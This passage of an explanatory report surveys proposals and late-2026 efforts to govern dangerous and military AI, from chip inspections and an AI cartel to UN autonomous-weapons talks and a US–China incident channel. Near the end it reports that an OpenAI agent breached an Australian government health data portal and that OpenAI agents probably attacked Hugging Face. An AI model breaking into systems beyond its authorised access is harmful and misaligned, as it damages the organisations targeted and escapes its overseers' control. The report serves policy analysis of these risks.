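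Inspectors could also pull finished devices off the production line and examine them in detail. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in a thousand at random. If a cheat had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. With 5,000 the chance would be more than 99 per cent, but with a single device it would be only 0.1 per cent. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a secret training programme than at preventing the theft of a model, which may take only one compromised device.

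The scheme is still a proposal, and countries would also have to register or retire the powerful chips they already own. Hendrycks and colleagues mention another possibility, in which an AI inspector reads a data centre's code and reports only whether anyone there is building a forbidden model. This could in principle protect trade secrets that a human inspector might remember. Both countries would first have to agree on an AI they trusted.

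#### Rewards and penalties

Brundage proposes that access to the latest chips depend on following the standards. If a country broke them, suppliers could stop deliveries or even switch off its chips remotely. Governments could add tariffs or embargoes and, in extreme cases, threaten force. He distinguishes this from a preventive attack, because the target would know which rule it had broken.

The threat of losing access to chips would weigh more on China than on America, though, because the main suppliers are in the United States and friendly countries. China is unlikely to welcome an agreement that only its rival can enforce, and the threat will weaken as China makes more of its own chips. Brundage also proposes rewards, such as early access to new commercial uses of AI. He warns that past arms control agreements took years to negotiate and develop, so governments should start now.

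#### An AI cartel

In their chapter of the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about controlling AI itself, which they place in a "dead zone" for arms control because inspections would have to be so intrusive. They instead propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems recognisable, with watermarks, separate hardware or special safety procedures. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as higher prices from government customers and access to markets closed to outsiders.

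If this worked, inspectors could examine military AI without searching the whole economy. But armed forces increasingly want the same models as everyone else. A cheating government could also leave off the watermark. To catch it, inspectors would have to look for military work on supposedly civilian computers, which is the kind of inspection the cartel was meant to avoid.

### Riding out the transition

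A government could instead assume that neither threats nor agreements will stop its rivals. In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AGI development takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. They propose making the AI industry and the systems it depends on more resilient, and developing ways to counter rivals' fast-changing military AI.

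Some proposals for restraint draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War. Missile submarines, for example, made a surprise attack much less attractive, even though they did not stop either superpower from building more missiles. Similarly, a country with backup data centres, spare electrical equipment and well-protected command networks would have less to fear from coming second in a race to AGI.

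That could also weaken the incentive to race. In the original example from RAND's model of the race, winning was worth 100, coming second was worth 20, and hurrying lowered both countries' payoffs by 10. If better preparation raised the value of coming second to 70, a country would expect 84 from hurrying alone and 85 if neither country hurried. It would then gain from hurrying only if it expected its rival to hurry too.

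The strategy conflicts with MAIM, because Frelinger and Mueller want AI projects to survive attacks, while Hendrycks and colleagues want them to remain easy to disable. A Chinese official who believed in MAIM might see a well-protected American data centre as preparation for a bid to dominate the world. Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues partly addresses this problem by listing reassurance, alongside protection and the threat of retaliation, as a way to avert attacks on AGI projects. A government could protect its data centres while letting rivals see more of the work done there. Retaliation is the least reliable of these methods against secret sabotage, since the victim may not know whom to punish.

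A government can begin preparing without anyone else's consent or an accurate forecast of when AGI will arrive. But preparation limits the damage weapons do without preventing anyone from making them, and poorer countries might be unable to afford much of it.

### What exists in late 2026

Some laws already apply. A state that has joined the Biological Weapons Convention would break it by developing a pathogen as a weapon, whether AI or the state's own scientists designed it. The European Union's AI Act is binding and covers general-purpose models, but it exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

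Five other efforts deal more directly with dangerous or military uses of AI, but none has yet created a new legal duty for a government.

| Effort | Does it bind anyone? | Does it cover general-purpose AI? |
|---|---|---|
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Not yet | Only as part of a weapon that chooses and attacks targets |
| Statements on human control of nuclear launch | Politically, not legally | Yes, but only for decisions about nuclear weapons |
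| US–China AI dialogue | No binding duties announced | Yes |
| White House accord | No, it is voluntary | Yes, for the companies that signed |
| Developers' usage rules | Customers, by contract | Yes, but they are hard to enforce on downloaded models |

#### Autonomous weapons

The UN talks take place under a 1980 convention that restricts conventional weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 an expert group agreed on the elements of possible rules for autonomous weapons but did not settle their legal form, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The next month, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’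 autonomous weapons* (2026).

The convention's 128 members met in Geneva from 16 November. Campaigners wanted them to allow one year to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). After talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, the members instead gave experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

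The convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block what most want. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks and that the United States also opposed binding rules. These are two of the countries whose weapons those rules would most need to cover.

Even a strong protocol would leave out most of the ways AGI could do harm. The talks concern weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, some of which do not use AI, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. They would not cover a model that designed a virus or planned an invasion, and might not cover a system that recommends targets for people to approve. Prompt Media cites Lavender and The Gospel, which the Israeli army has reportedly used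 to help identify targets in Gaza, and warns that people working with such systems may approve recommendations automatically.

#### Human control of military decisions

Most nuclear-armed states have said that people will remain in control of nuclear launches. Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China agreed on this principle in November 2024. Their statement included no means of verification, and outsiders would struggle to check how a secret command system worked.

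On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced what sounded like a much broader understanding. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) has a fuller quotation, in which he added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

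The Chinese account was vaguer. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Even Bessent's version leaves unclear what counts as a major action, and whether a person who only switches on a weapon is "involved" in its later attacks. Bessent made the announcement on the last scheduled day of the Geneva conference, where his government was resisting binding rules on such weapons.

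#### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and create a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the first meeting was due by November. Bessent later said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

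InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House did not say when the US-China channel for AI incidents would open, which incidents it would cover or what information the two governments would share. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

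In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the two governments might use the channel to alert each other if an AI agent broke into computers in either country. Australia says an OpenAI agent has already breached one of its government health data portals. Triolo thinks each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. Even then, a government could not send a warning until someone had noticed the incident, and OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face.

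The channel might prevent an accidental war, because a government could explain that it had not ordered an attack, but it would do little to stop a deliberate one. Rivalry also limits what the talks can achieve. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. The meeting produced promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

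#### Company promises

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit noted that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Its terms deal with how companies supervise themselves and do not limit what a government may do with the models it buys.

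Developers' usage rules are more specific, and a company can suspend a customer who breaks them. Anthropic kept its ban on fully autonomous weapons despite pressure from the Pentagon, which could turn to other suppliers. A competitor with looser rules can therefore undo much of what a strict company achieves. A developer also cannot easily enforce its rules on people who have downloaded its model.
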